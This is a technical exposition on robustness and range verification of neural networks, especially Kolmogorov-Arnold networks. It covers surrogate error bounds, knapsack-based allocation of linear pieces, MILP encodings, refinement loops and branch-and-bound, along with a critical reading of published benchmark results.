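Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) show this for sigmoid networks in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*. Their example has two inputs between $-1$ and 1 and two hidden sigmoid nodes, each receiving values in $[-2, 2]$. The classification is robust if the difference between the two output scores is always positive. They bound each sigmoid with one line above and one below.

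Two lines chosen to enclose the curve in a small area are about 0.055 apart vertically. With these lines, the bounds on the difference between the scores are $[-0.079, 6.073]$, so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of the interval are about 0.34 apart, six times as far. With the tangents, the bounds are $[0.177, 5.817]$, and the proof succeeds.

This is because the extreme values of this network's output depend on the extreme values of its sigmoids, so accuracy at the ends of the interval matters more than accuracy in the middle. At $z = 2$, the sigmoid reaches 0.881. The upper tangent touches it there, while the closer line allows values up to 0.935. The same holds for the lower lines at $z = -2$.

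The same effect appears in benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared three tools that choose their lines by different rules. They measured the average distance within which each could certify robustness on 20 networks. VeriNet gave the best result on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, often by a margin of only 0.0001.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define tightness for the whole network, so that one approximation is tighter than another only if it always certifies robustness over a larger distance. Finding the tightest one is a non-convex optimization problem over all units at once, but they solve two special cases. For networks with one hidden layer, they search for the best lines with a gradient-based method. For networks without negative weights, they prove that their rule for choosing each neuron's tightest lines, which aims to keep the intervals passed between layers narrow,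 also gives the tightest result for the network. In these two cases, the certified distance increased by up to 251 percent compared with the other tools.

A piecewise linear surrogate with a smaller error can also give a looser bound. With four equal pieces, the pinned surrogate for $z^2$ on $[-1, 1]$ has an error of 0.0625 and is exact at $z = 0$. With five, the error falls to 0.04, but the middle piece lies 0.04 above the curve at zero. If the verifier reuses these surrogates for the single input $z = 0$, it computes an upper bound of 0.0625 with four pieces and 0.08 with five. Reducing $e$ without moving the surrogate cannot loosen the bound, because the new set of allowed outputs lies inside the old one.

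### Errors in a feedback loop

A network that controls a machine receives the consequences of its own errors as new inputs. Each time step then acts like another layer, and the same recursion describes how the errors build up. Suppose that a machine's deviation $s_t$ from its target would grow by 20 percent per step without control, and that a network $f$ corrects it:

$$s_{t+1} = 1.2\,s_t + f(s_t).$$

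Suppose the controller $f$ has a slope between $-0.8$ and $-0.6$, and its surrogate network has a global error bound of $\delta = 0.01$. The machine's own slope is 1.2. If the verifier adds absolute values, existing error can double at every step, since $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and the bound reaches 10.2 after ten steps. But the controller's slope is negative, so it counteracts the growth. Keeping the signs gives a combined slope between 0.4 and 0.6, so the total error never exceeds $0.01/(1 - 0.6) = 0.025$, however long the machine runs.

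*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), describes a method that avoids tracking the error over time. The method starts from a baseline controller that is known to be stable but takes too long to compute on the machine. A typical baseline is model predictive control, which chooses each command by solving an optimization problem about the machine's future motion. A neural network that imitates the baseline is faster but has no stability guarantee of its own.

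For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the baseline's commands are a piecewise linear function of the machine's state. Linear constraints with binary variables can therefore describe both the baseline and a ReLU network exactly, and one MILP can find the largest difference between their commands over all relevant states. Some versions of model predictive control remain stable under any disturbance from a given set. If the largest difference lies within that set, the network behaves like the baseline with a tolerable disturbance, so the loop is stable. The baseline's stability proof already covers disturbances at every step, so the verifier has to check only one step.

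The difference in this method is between two controllers and does not include curve-fitting error, which a KAN controller would add. If the baseline tolerates a disturbance of 0.1 and the surrogate network differs from the baseline by at most 0.07, the fitting error $\delta$ must be at most 0.03 for the proof to hold. Placing error variables in the same program would account for the fitting error there, which could lower the total but not raise it.

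Schwan and colleagues also derive a direct stability condition, which a solver can check through a mixed-integer program with quadratic terms. In their power converter experiments, this condition verified more controllers than an earlier method that combines the largest difference with the network's steepest slope, but the quadratic program takes longer to solve.

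## Dividing a budget of pieces among units, and the measured results

The global error bound is a weighted sum, $\delta = \sum_u S_u e_u$, so a piece reduces it more in some units than in others. Schwartz and colleagues therefore treat the pieces as a budget. Each of the $N$ units has a trade-off table that gives its local error bound $e_u(p)$ for every number of pieces $p$. With $B$ pieces in total, the task is to choose the numbers $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ that

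$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{u=1}^{N} S_u\, e_u(p_u) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u=1}^{N} p_u \le B.$$

The total $B$ stands in for the number of binary variables, and so for the solver's workload.

Suppose a network has two units whose weighted errors $S \cdot e$ are $8/p^2$ and $1/p^2$, and the budget is six pieces. There are five ways to spend all of it:

| Pieces for the two units | Weighted error, unit 1 | Weighted error, unit 2 | Total |
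|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 8.00 | 0.04 | 8.04 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 2.06 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

Dividing the pieces equally among the units gives a global error bound of 1.0. Moving one piece from the second unit to the first lowers the bound to 0.75, and moving another raises it again.

### The cube-root rule

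The best shares follow a simple formula if every unit obeys the square law, so that its weighted error is $a_u/p_u^2$ for some constant $a_u$. Treat the numbers of pieces as continuous for a moment. Adding a small amount to $p_u$ reduces the total at the rate $2a_u/p_u^3$. If this rate were higher for one unit than for another, shifting some of the budget between them would lower the total, so at the optimum all the rates are equal. Therefore $p_u$ is proportional to the cube root of $a_u$:

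$$p_u = B\,\frac{a_u^{1/3}}{\sum_v a_v^{1/3}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\big(\sum_v a_v^{1/3}\big)^3}{B^2}.$$

In the example, the cube roots of 8 and 1 are 2 and 1, so the shares are 4 and 2 and the total is $27/36 = 0.75$.

The constant $a_u$ is roughly $S_u \big(\int \sqrt{|\psi_u''|}\,dz\big)^2/8$, by the earlier estimate for pinned breakpoints. A unit whose sensitivity weight is eight times larger therefore gets only twice as many pieces.

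Good breakpoints within a unit make all the pieces' errors equal, because the unit's error is that of its worst piece. Errors add up across units, so the best allocation equalizes the benefit of one more piece in each unit, which leaves the weighted errors unequal (0.5 and 0.25 in the example).

Equal shares give $\delta = N^2 \sum_u a_u / B^2$. The gain from optimizing the shares depends on how unevenly the constants $a_u$ are spread. If half the units have constants 1,000 times larger than the rest, the optimal shares reduce $\delta$ by a factor of 3. If only a tenth of the units have the larger constants, the factor is almost 15. In that case, with an average of three pieces per unit, the units with larger constants would receive about 16 pieces each and the others one or two.

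Units that are nearly straight offer another saving. One of the test functions, the product $xy$, has an exact representation as a small KAN, because

$$xy = \tfrac12 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac12 (x^2 + y^2).$$

One hidden node holds $x + y$ and the other holds $x^2 + y^2$. Three of the six units are straight lines and need one piece each. Suppose $x$ and $y$ lie in $[-1, 1]$ and the budget is 18 pieces. An even split of three pieces per unit gives $\delta = 0.33$. Giving the lines one piece each, the two inner squares four each and the outer square seven gives $\delta = 0.10$. A trained network may find another representation in which no unit is exactly straight.

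### Solving the allocation exactly

Real trade-off tables do not follow the square law exactly, and each unit must get a whole number of pieces. The exact problem is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, where items are grouped into classes and the goal is to choose exactly one item from each class so that total value is as large as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Here each class is a unit, and its items are the rows of that unit's trade-off table. An item's weight is its number of pieces, and its value is the error it saves.

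Schwartz and colleagues prove that the decision version of the multiple-choice knapsack problem is NP-complete. This version asks whether some choice of one item from each class stays within a given weight and reaches a given value. It is in NP because a proposed choice can be checked quickly by adding up its weights and values. To show that it is NP-hard, they turn each item of an ordinary knapsack problem into a class of two options, "take it" and "leave it", where "leave it" has zero weight and zero value. A fast method for the multiple-choice version would then solve every ordinary knapsack problem.

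This hardness is of a mild type. Cacchiani, Iori and colleagues (2022), in *Knapsack problems*, count the multiple-choice version among the problems that are NP-hard only in the weak sense, which means that dynamic programming solves them quickly unless the numbers in the input are very large. Let $F_u(b)$ be the smallest weighted error that units $u, u+1, \ldots, N$ can reach together with $b$ pieces. The program tries every number of pieces for unit $u$ and leaves the rest to the later units:

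$$F_u(b) = \min_{1 \le p \le k}\big\{ S_u\, e_u(p) + F_{u+1}(b - p) \big\}.$$

The recursion starts with $F_{N+1}(b) = 0$ for $b \ge 0$ and treats negative budgets as impossible. With $N$ units, up to $B$ budgets and $k$ options, the running time is $O(BNk)$.

No unit can use more than $k$ pieces, so $B$ never needs to exceed $Nk$, and the running time is at most proportional to $N^2k^2$. Allocating the pieces therefore takes polynomial time once the trade-off tables exist. The NP-completeness proof relies on weights that can be arbitrarily large, but here they run from 1 to $k$.

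For the weather-forecasting KAN, with 2,784 units, 16 options each and an average of five pieces, the dynamic program takes about 620 million elementary steps. That is practical, but faster methods exist. *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (Pawlewicz, 2026) gives an exact algorithm that takes $O(n + w^4)$ time, where $n$ is the total number of items and $w$ is the largest difference in weight within a class. Here $n = 44{,}544$ and $w = 15$, so both terms are around 50,000, and the running time does not depend on the total budget. The paper mentions a closely related use, in which a tracking system chooses how many bits of measurement data to collect from each of many sensors, under a limit on the total.

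The algorithm starts from a greedy allocation. Every unit first gets one piece, and each further piece goes to the unit where it reduces the weighted error most. In the two-unit example, the successive reductions are 6, 1.11 and 0.39 for unit 1 and 0.75 and 0.14 for unit 2. Taking the four largest gives unit 1 a total of 4 pieces and unit 2 a total of 2. The greedy allocation is optimal whenever the reductions within each unit never grow, as under the square law.

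A greedy choice that looks only one piece ahead can fail when a table has a plateau. Suppose the weighted errors for one to four pieces are $1, 0.25, 0.25, 0$ in one unit and $0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05$ in another, with five pieces available. The first unit's errors are those of $z^2$ on the coarse grid used earlier, where a third piece brought no improvement. The greedy choice assigns two pieces to the first unit and three to the second, for a total error of 0.35. Assigning four and one gives 0.30. Pawlewicz's version avoids this mistake by treating the increase from two to four pieces as a single step, which reduces the error by 0.125 per piece. It can still leave up to $w - 1$ pieces unassigned, so the algorithm then searches nearby allocations for the true optimum.

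In their experiments Schwartz and colleagues use a 0-1 integer program instead. A binary variable $x_{u,p}$ equals 1 if unit $u$ gets $p$ pieces, and the constraints are

$$\sum_p x_{u,p} = 1 \ \text{ for every } u, \qquad \sum_u \sum_p p\, x_{u,p} \le B.$$

This program has many binary variables but is far easier to solve than the verification MILP. Its LP relaxation has an optimal solution that splits at most one unit between two options.

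For a network with several outputs, the verifier can compute a separate allocation for each output, or it can use one allocation that minimizes the sum of the outputs' global error bounds by summing each unit's sensitivity weights across outputs.

### Fewest pieces or smallest error

The first version of the article instead fixed the global error bound $\delta$ and minimized the number of pieces. The errors then act as weights, but they are real numbers, which cannot index a dynamic program's table. Schwartz and colleagues therefore assumed that every error is a multiple of a small constant $c$, which makes the budget $W = \delta/c$ units of error and the running time $O(WNk)$.

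A sound implementation must round the errors up to such multiples, which wastes up to $c$ per unit. To keep the total waste below a tenth of $\delta$ in a network with 2,784 units, $W$ must be at least 27,840. The later formulation needs no rounding and can also solve the first version's problem. One run of the dynamic program gives the smallest error for every total number of pieces up to $B$, and the first total whose error is at most $\delta$ is the fewest pieces required.

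Fixing the total number of pieces also makes it possible to compare allocations directly. In the first version, the equal-share method used a fixed number of pieces per unit, while the optimized method used as many as it needed to meet its error target, so a narrower interval could have come from more pieces or from better-placed ones.

Schwartz and colleagues set the target to 3.4 times the smallest approximation error achieved on any single unit. If that definition is taken literally, no allocation can meet the target for an output that sums four or more units. Each of those units has a sensitivity weight of 1 and an error at least as large as the smallest, so $\delta$ is at least four times the smallest error. Each output in the weather-forecasting KAN sums 16 units, so the implementation must have used a different definition, which the article does not give.

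### The test networks

The networks use FastKAN, an implementation that builds each learned activation from Gaussian bumps because they train faster than B-splines. Schwartz and colleagues fit the surrogates, divide the pieces and solve the MILPs with Gurobi. The later version tests boxes with radii from 0.01 to 5 around a centre and gives each unit two to seven pieces on average. The following table lists eight of its fourteen networks.

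| Network | What it learns | Layer sizes | Units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fbessel | $J_0(20x)$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 20 |
| fexp | $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1) + x_2^2)$ | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 30 |
| fxy | $x_1x_2$ | 2, 2, 1 | 6 | 60 |
| fexp4 | a nested function of four inputs | 4, 4, 2, 1 | 26 | 260 |
| fexp100 | $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{100}\sum_i \sin^2(\pi x_i/2)\big)$ | 100, 1, 1 | 101 | 1,010 |
| prosthetic | knee angles from sensor readings | 50, 8, 4, 5 | 452 | 3,616 |
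| weather | a six-hour forecast | 168, 16, 6 | 2,784 | 22,272 |
| acopf_14 | voltages and power flows in a small grid | 22, 32, 186 | 6,656 | 53,248 |

The others learn a Legendre function, a spherical harmonic, two elliptic integrals, a function with noisy training data, and the solution of a heat equation.

FastKAN can also apply layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer by their mean and spread. The MILP encoding has no constraints for this operation, so the results hold only for networks without it. The largest networks appear to omit it, since the last three in the table have exactly eight parameters per unit, which leaves none for the trained scale and shift that usually accompany layer normalization.

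### What optimized allocation changed

The clearest improvement is on the largest network that finished, the weather-forecasting KAN. At radius 0.01, its interval was 0.715 wide with equal shares and 0.511 wide with optimized ones, a reduction of 29 percent. Both intervals should contain the true range, so that range is at most 0.511 wide, and at least 0.204 of the equal-share width was approximation error.

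Such a gain is plausible for a network with so many units. The 2,688 units in the first layer outnumber the 96 in the second, and their errors pass through curves of different steepness, so their sensitivity weights can differ widely. Each unit also has only a few pieces, which leaves large errors to reduce.

The first version reports much smaller gains. In 65 tests with five radii from 0.05 to 1, the optimized surrogates gave a narrower interval in 59, the same width in two and a wider one in four. The average widths on the eight tasks listed differ by less than 5 percent, although Schwartz and colleagues conclude that careful allocation vastly improves the result. For the weather-forecasting KAN, both averages are 7.08. These differences are well below the 15 to 20 percent gap at which the solver was allowed to stop.

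At least two differences between the versions could explain the contrast. The first version allowed up to 262 pieces per unit on most networks, so the approximation error was probably small under either allocation. It also used larger boxes, and on a large box most of the width comes from the network's own variation, which no allocation can remove.

In the later version's table, equal shares gave narrower intervals in some cases, including the product $xy$ and the prosthesis KAN, although the abstract states that optimized allocation gives consistently narrower intervals. Each result comes from a single run, and nobody has yet measured how much the gains would vary among networks trained on the same task from different starting points.

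### Why a smaller error bound can widen the interval

The knapsack minimizes $\delta$, but a smaller $\delta$ does not guarantee a narrower interval on a particular box. If the box keeps a unit's input on a flat part of its curve, the sensitivity weights of the units that feed into that unit are too large, because they use the curve's steepest slope.

For example, let a network compute $y = C(A(x_1)) + B(x_2)$, where $C(z) = z^2$ on $[-2, 2]$. The steepest slope of $C$ is 4, so the sensitivity weights of $A$ and $B$ are 4 and 1. Suppose the surrogates of $A$ and $B$ each have an error of $1/p^2$ with $p$ pieces, the surrogate of $C$ is accurate, and six pieces are available for $A$ and $B$. Three pieces each give $\delta = 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.56$. The optimum is four pieces for $A$ and two for $B$, with $\delta = 4/16 + 1/4 = 0.50$.

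Suppose that on a small input box the surrogate of $A$ stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and the surrogate of $B$ is almost constant. With equal shares, the input of $C$ can reach $0.1 + 0.11 = 0.21$, so $C$ contributes about 0.04 to the width of the output interval and the error of $B$ contributes 0.22, for a total of 0.27. With the optimized shares, $C$ contributes 0.03 and the error of $B$ contributes 0.50, so the interval has width 0.53, about twice as wide, even though this allocation has the smaller $\delta$.

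It is unknown whether this happened with $xy$ or the prosthesis, but the two networks have two and three layers of units, so they contain the necessary structure. Recomputing the sensitivity weights for each box would use the slopes relevant to that box, and the knapsack can be solved again quickly. The trade-off tables, which take longer to compute, could be reused.

### The Bessel network

The network for $J_0(20x)$ has only one unit, so we can work out by hand where the width of its interval comes from. For a single unit, the MILP returns the range of the surrogate on the input box, extended by the local error bound $e$ on each side. At radius 0.01 the published width is 1.046.

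The target function, $J_0(20x)$, barely changes on such a small box. For inputs within 0.01 of zero, it stays between 0.990 and 1. Even around its steepest point, where the slope is 11.6, it varies by at most 0.23 over an interval of length 0.02. A pinned surrogate is no steeper than the curve it approximates, so the same limit applies to it. If the network fits its target, the error band $2e$ contributes at least 0.81 to the published width. For a box around zero, it accounts for nearly all of the width, and $e$ is about 0.52.

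The error band is probably the cause, rather than a poor fit between the network and its target. To vary by 1.046 on this box, the network's output would need an average slope of 52, more than four times the steepest slope of the target.

An error of this size is not surprising if the surrogate covers a much larger interval than the box. Between $-1$ and $1$ the function $J_0(20x)$ has 13 turning points, while a surrogate with seven pieces has at most six. It has to cut straight through several of the waves. On the small box alone, a single chord would be accurate to

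$$\frac{0.02^2 \cdot 200}{8} = 0.01,$$

and the interval would be about 0.02 wide.

The first version supports this reading. Its average width for the Bessel function over the five radii was 1.03 with optimized surrogates and 1.05 with equal shares. On boxes centred at zero, the exact widths of the target function at those radii range from 0.23 to 1.40 and average 1.04. With up to 262 pieces available, the surrogate seems to have followed the curve closely, and the interval mostly reflected the function. (A sound interval cannot be narrower than the true range. The average of 1.03 therefore implies that the network differs slightly from its target or that the boxes had a different centre.)

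In the later version, the result at radius 0.01 is probably correct but gives almost no information about the network, because the interval's width of 1.046 is three quarters of the whole range of $J_0$ ($-0.40$ to 1). Comparing two allocations on this benchmark mainly measures how well each one places a few breakpoints.

### The comparison with interval bound propagation

The later version also lists the intervals from IBP. At radius 0.01, they match those from the equal-share MILP to three decimals on seven of the thirteen networks that finished. This suggests that the IBP calculation uses the same surrogates and error bounds as the MILP, rather than the exact range of each unit.

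The structure of the networks explains part of the agreement. In fbessel, fexp and fexp100, no value feeds more than one unit, so there are no dependencies for IBP to ignore. IBP and a fully solved MILP must therefore return the same interval on them when they use the same surrogates and errors. If IBP used the exact range of the unit instead of a surrogate, it would be exact on the Bessel network. It would then give about 0.01 for a box around zero, provided the network fits its target.

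If the inference is right, it is another possible explanation for why IBP gave narrower intervals than the optimized surrogates on two networks. IBP with the equal-share surrogates can give narrower intervals than a fully solved MILP only if the MILP uses different surrogates. The published comparison would then not show how the MILP compares with IBP using exact unit ranges, which takes a fraction of the time. Exact IBP could well give narrower intervals on small boxes, where the error bands are wide compared with the true range.

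### Running times

In the first version, optimizing the surrogates was expensive. The times below are averages over the five radii, in seconds.

| Task | Equal shares | Optimized | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 0.41 | 4.61 | 11 |
| Function of 100 inputs | 3.16 | 57.40 | 18 |
| Prosthesis | 266.38 | 484.93 | 1.8 |
| Weather | 288.08 | 744.68 | 2.6 |

Schwartz and colleagues attribute the additional time to the dynamic program. They point out that a user has to run it only once per network.

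According to the later version, the two methods take roughly the same time overall because solving the MILPs takes far longer than the preparation. The lower cap on pieces probably helps keep the preparation short, since a trade-off table with 16 rows takes much less work than one with 262, at least in the part of the dynamic program that depends on the number of pieces.

The solver did not finish the largest network, acopf_14, within 1,000 seconds. This network uses electrical loads to predict 186 voltages and power flows at the optimal operating point of a standard test grid with 14 connection points. It has 53,248 parameters, about 2.4 times as many as the weather-forecasting KAN, but 31 times as many outputs. Each output needs one minimization and one maximization, which makes 372 optimization problems. Each output depends on only 736 units, compared with 2,704 for a weather output, so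 the number of outputs may have been a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. The separate problems could run in parallel.

### KANs against ordinary networks

In the first version, Schwartz and colleagues also tested whether KANs are easier to verify than ordinary networks. For each task, they trained an ordinary network on the same data as the KAN and adjusted both networks until their test accuracy was similar. They verified the ordinary networks with gurobi-ml, a package that writes a trained network as a MILP, and with LiRPA, a tool that propagates linear bounds through the layers. The table gives the average widths of the output intervals and the times in seconds.

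| Task | KAN, optimized | Ordinary, gurobi-ml | Ordinary, LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 1.03 (4.6 s) | 1.10 (0.2 s) | 5.43 (0.4 s) |
| $xy$ | 0.50 (5.8 s) | 0.52 (0.02 s) | 0.57 (0.2 s) |
| Exponential, 2 inputs | 2.45 (4.9 s) | 2.52 (0.2 s) | 5.24 (0.5 s) |
| Exponential, 4 inputs | 1.08 (29 s) | 3.62 (74 s) | 8.90 (1.2 s) |
| Exponential, 100 inputs | 0.84 (57 s) | 888 (301 s) | 254 (5.3 s) |
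| Heat equation | 1.75 (9.1 s) | 0.33 (3.7 s) | 1.04 (0.4 s) |
| Prosthesis | 10.22 (485 s) | 1.29 (1.8 s) | 2.94 (0.2 s) |
| Weather | 7.08 (745 s) | 2.63 (7.5 s) | 5.40 (0.2 s) |

The KAN intervals are narrower on the five function-learning tasks and wider on the other three. In the pairwise table, the KAN interval is narrower than LiRPA's in 38 of the 65 tests and narrower than gurobi-ml's in 20. The accompanying text gives 27 for gurobi-ml, which is the number of tests in which the KAN interval was wider than LiRPA's.

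These intervals can be wide either because the verifier is imprecise or because the network's output really varies that much. Two networks with the same test accuracy can behave differently on inputs far from the test data. Schwartz and colleagues also evaluated networks on 10,000 random inputs, which gives a lower estimate of how wide the true range is. Reporting that estimate beside every interval, for both types of network, would help separate the verifier's imprecision from real variation in the output.

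The most striking difference, 0.84 against 888 for the function of 100 inputs, is due more to the time limit than to KANs. The target function always lies between 1 and $e \approx 2.72$, so it cannot vary by more than 1.72. A fully solved MILP would have found the exact range of the ordinary network, which cannot be wider than LiRPA's interval of 254, so the solver must have stopped early. The running time of 301 seconds is consistent with two optimizations that each reached a limit of 150 seconds.

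On the two tasks with real-world data, the KANs also have many more units than the ordinary networks, 108 times as many for weather forecasting and 42 times as many for the prosthesis. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that KANs' structure may offer distinct advantages for verification. The results on the small functions are compatible with that idea, but on the weather data the KAN took 100 times as long as gurobi-ml and gave an interval 2.7 times as wide.

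## What an inconclusive answer means and how to refine the surrogate

Suppose the property to prove is that the network's output never exceeds a limit $c$. When the solver stops, it returns a proven upper bound $U$ and usually its best solution, which includes an input $x$ for the network. There are four possible outcomes:

- $U$ is at most $c$, so the property holds.
- The solution's output is above $c$, and the original network's output at $x$ is too. The network violates the property, and $x$ is a real counterexample.
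- The solution's output is above $c$, but the original network's output at $x$ is not. The counterexample is spurious, and the property remains undecided.
- The solver runs out of time with $U$ above $c$ and no solution above $c$. The property again remains undecided.

The bound $U$ remains valid if the solver stops early, so a verifier can end the run as soon as $U$ falls to $c$. Bunel and colleagues note that a proof doesn't need the exact optimum, although the optimum gives the margin by which the property holds.

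A spurious counterexample shows only that the property holds at the input $x$, and another input may still violate it. The original network's output at $x$ is a lower bound on its true maximum, so every run narrows the range in which that maximum can lie.

Real counterexamples can also expose errors in a verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared several tools on 100 images and a network with sigmoid activations. Earlier work had reported proofs of robustness for 96 of the images, but an attack showed that at most 92 such proofs could be correct.

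### A violation caused by an error variable

The small KAN from the discussion of the $2\delta$ margin computes

$$y = x^2 - 4\left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Its true maximum is $\tfrac13$, so it satisfies the property $y \le 0.6$. As before, the surrogate for $x^2$ is the single chord $x$ with $e = \tfrac14$, and the other unit's error is negligible.

The solver finds an output of 0.8125 at $x = 0.625$. The chord contributes 0.625, the error variable adds 0.25, and the second unit subtracts 0.0625. The original network's output at this input is 0.328, so the counterexample is spurious. The error variable alone causes the violation, because the surrogate's output never exceeds 0.5625 without it.

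The solver's error value has the wrong sign. At $x = 0.625$ the chord lies 0.234 above the curve, so the true error is $-0.234$, but the solver set it to $+0.25$. The difference of 0.484 is the whole gap between the solver's output and the true output. Since $x^2$ is convex, restricting the error to $[-\tfrac14, 0]$ would lower the bound to 0.5625 and prove the property without adding another piece.

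The stricter property $y \le 0.35$ also holds, but proving it without that restriction takes six equal pieces:

| Pieces for $x^2$ | Local error bound | Computed upper bound | True output at the solver's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.813 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.453 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.368 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.363 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.353 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.342 | 0.332 |

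### Pulina and Tacchella's loop

An early refinement loop for neural networks dates from 2010. Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, enclosed the sigmoid in boxes and made the boxes narrower after each spurious counterexample:

1. Divide the sigmoid's input axis into cells of width $p$, starting with $p = 0.5$. The sigmoid rises with a slope of at most $\tfrac14$, so on each cell it stays inside a box of height $p/4$.
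2. Use the solver HySAT to search for a region of inputs that could push the output outside its limits, given these boxes. If there is none, the network is safe.
3. Otherwise, run the original network at the midpoint of the region. If the output breaks the limits, the network is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, divide $p$ by 1.1 and start again.

Pulina and Tacchella call this "counterexample triggered" refinement. The counterexample only starts another round, which narrows every cell of every neuron. In the better-known counterexample-guided method, the counterexample also determines where to refine.

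Their three-neuron test network predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's position from six joint angles. The loop proved that the output stays within $\pm0.6$ metres in the first round and within $\pm0.575$ metres in the eleventh, and it found a real violation of $\pm0.55$ metres in the twelfth. The largest absolute output is therefore between 0.55 and 0.575 metres, and the limits closest to it took the most rounds to decide.

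The limit of $\pm0.35$ took eight rounds, although the network exceeds it by at least 0.2. A likely reason is that HySAT returns any suspicious region rather than the worst one, and the midpoint check can miss a violation elsewhere in that region.

Starting with narrow cells would avoid some rounds but can be much slower. HySAT proved a limit of $\pm0.65$ in 0.13 seconds with $p = 0.5$, in 30 seconds with $p = 0.05$ and in about 27 hours with $p = 0.005$. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) later tested the leading solvers of the time on the same type of problem and described it as an outstanding challenge for such tools.

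Chords would have needed far fewer cells. After ten refinements, $p$ is about 0.19 and the boxes are 0.048 high. A chord surrogate with the original width of 0.5 has an error of at most 0.003, because its error shrinks with the square of the width.

Pulina and Tacchella also added each spurious counterexample to the training set, labelled with the network's own output, and retrained the network in every round. The provable limit fell from $\pm0.575$ to $\pm0.45$. In some cases, however, they could no longer prove limits after retraining that had held before. Retraining also produces a different network, so in a KAN every retrained curve would need a new surrogate.

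### Adding pieces only where they matter

Schwartz and colleagues do not refine their surrogates, but they suggest a similar loop that gradually raises the total number of pieces. A more selective loop could use the counterexample to choose the units:

1. Find the units whose error variables are at their limits in the solver's solution.
2. For each of these, compare the output in the solution with the true output of the curve at the same input.
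3. Give more pieces to the units with the largest differences, weighted by how strongly each unit affects the output near the counterexample.
4. Rebuild the MILP and solve it again.

The first step alone rules out few units. Once the solver has fixed the binary variables, the program is linear and has an optimum at a corner of its feasible region, so error variables that affect the output are usually at a limit, however small that limit is. In the example, both units' error variables are at a limit, but adding pieces for the second unit would not help. The comparison in the second step identifies the first unit as the one to refine, since the difference there is 0.484.

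The extra pieces need no new fitting if they are already in the trade-off tables. Adding pieces can loosen the upper bound at some points, as it did for $z^2$ at $z = 0$. The old and new bounds are both valid, so the verifier can keep the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds.

### Splitting the input box

A verifier can also split the input box and refit the surrogates on each part's narrower pre-activation intervals. It can then concentrate on the parts that are still undecided.

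A single chord for $x^2$ on each part is enough to prove the property $y \le 0.35$. On $[0, \tfrac12]$ the upper bound is 0.313, which proves the property there. On $[\tfrac12, 1]$ it is 0.453, so the verifier splits this half and gets bounds of 0.363 on $[\tfrac12, \tfrac34]$ and 0.328 on $[\tfrac34, 1]$. Splitting $[\tfrac12, \tfrac34]$ gives 0.332 and 0.341, which completes the proof. This takes seven small programs, none of which needs a binary variable for $x^2$.

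Splitting the input region can produce a number of parts that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 168 inputs of the weather-forecasting KAN would give $2^{168}$ boxes. Bunel and colleagues report that rules for splitting the input work well on small problems but require a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

Refitting takes less computation if the verifier has stored the single-piece errors from Bellman's dynamic program, about half a million numbers per unit on a grid of 1,000 steps. If the verifier extends a narrower interval outward to the nearest grid points, the interval covers part of the same grid. The stored errors still apply, so the verifier only has to repeat the search for the best breakpoints.

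The methods differ in how much earlier work they can reuse:

| Refinement | Work it can reuse | Work it must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower cells everywhere | None of the encoding or search | The whole encoding and search |
| More pieces at selected units | Intervals and trade-off tables | The MILP search |
| Splitting the input box | Parts already proven, stored single-piece errors | Intervals, breakpoints and MILPs for undecided parts |
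| Splitting units during the search | Subproblems already proven, most intervals | Bounds for the two new subproblems |

The verifier can start a new MILP search from the best run of the original network found so far, because any run of that network is a feasible solution of every refined program.

### GenBaB

The last row of the table describes GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' method, which extends branch-and-bound from ReLUs to curved functions. It bounds each curve with one line above and one below rather than with a fixed surrogate, and it divides a curve's interval only when the current bounds are too loose.

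Let $h(x)$ be the quantity that must stay positive, such as $c$ minus the network's output. GenBaB works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each curve with its bounding lines until it has a linear lower bound on $h$ in terms of the network's inputs. The minimum of this bound over the input box is easy to compute, and if it is positive, the property holds.

If the initial bound is not positive, GenBaB chooses a neuron whose value lies in $[l, u]$ and splits this interval at a point $p$. It draws new bounding lines on $[l, p]$ and $[p, u]$ and computes a new bound for each half. It discards every subproblem with a positive bound and continues to split the others until none remain or time runs out. A GPU handles many subproblems in parallel.

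The best split point is often away from the middle of the interval. For the unit $\psi(z) = (3z - z^3)/2$ on $[-2, 2]$, the tightest linear bounds are the constants $1$ and $-1$, and the area between them is 8. Splitting at zero, the midpoint and inflection point, reduces the total area to 6. Splitting near $1.26$ or $-1.26$ reduces it to about 5.4.

GenBaB computes such points in advance. For each type of function, it finds the split that gives the smallest total area on each of many intervals $[l, u]$ and stores it in a lookup table. During verification, it uses the entry for the closest interval. The preparation took 49 seconds for a sigmoid model and 112 seconds for a sine model.

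To choose a neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. Repeating the full calculation for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB reuses the first pass's linear bounds on each neuron's value in terms of the network's inputs. A split changes only the bounding lines for the functions that directly follow the neuron. GenBaB recomputes those lines and then substitutes the stored bounds, which skips the layers between the neuron and the input. An older rule for ReLU networks stops the calculation early and ignores some terms, so its estimates are less accurate.

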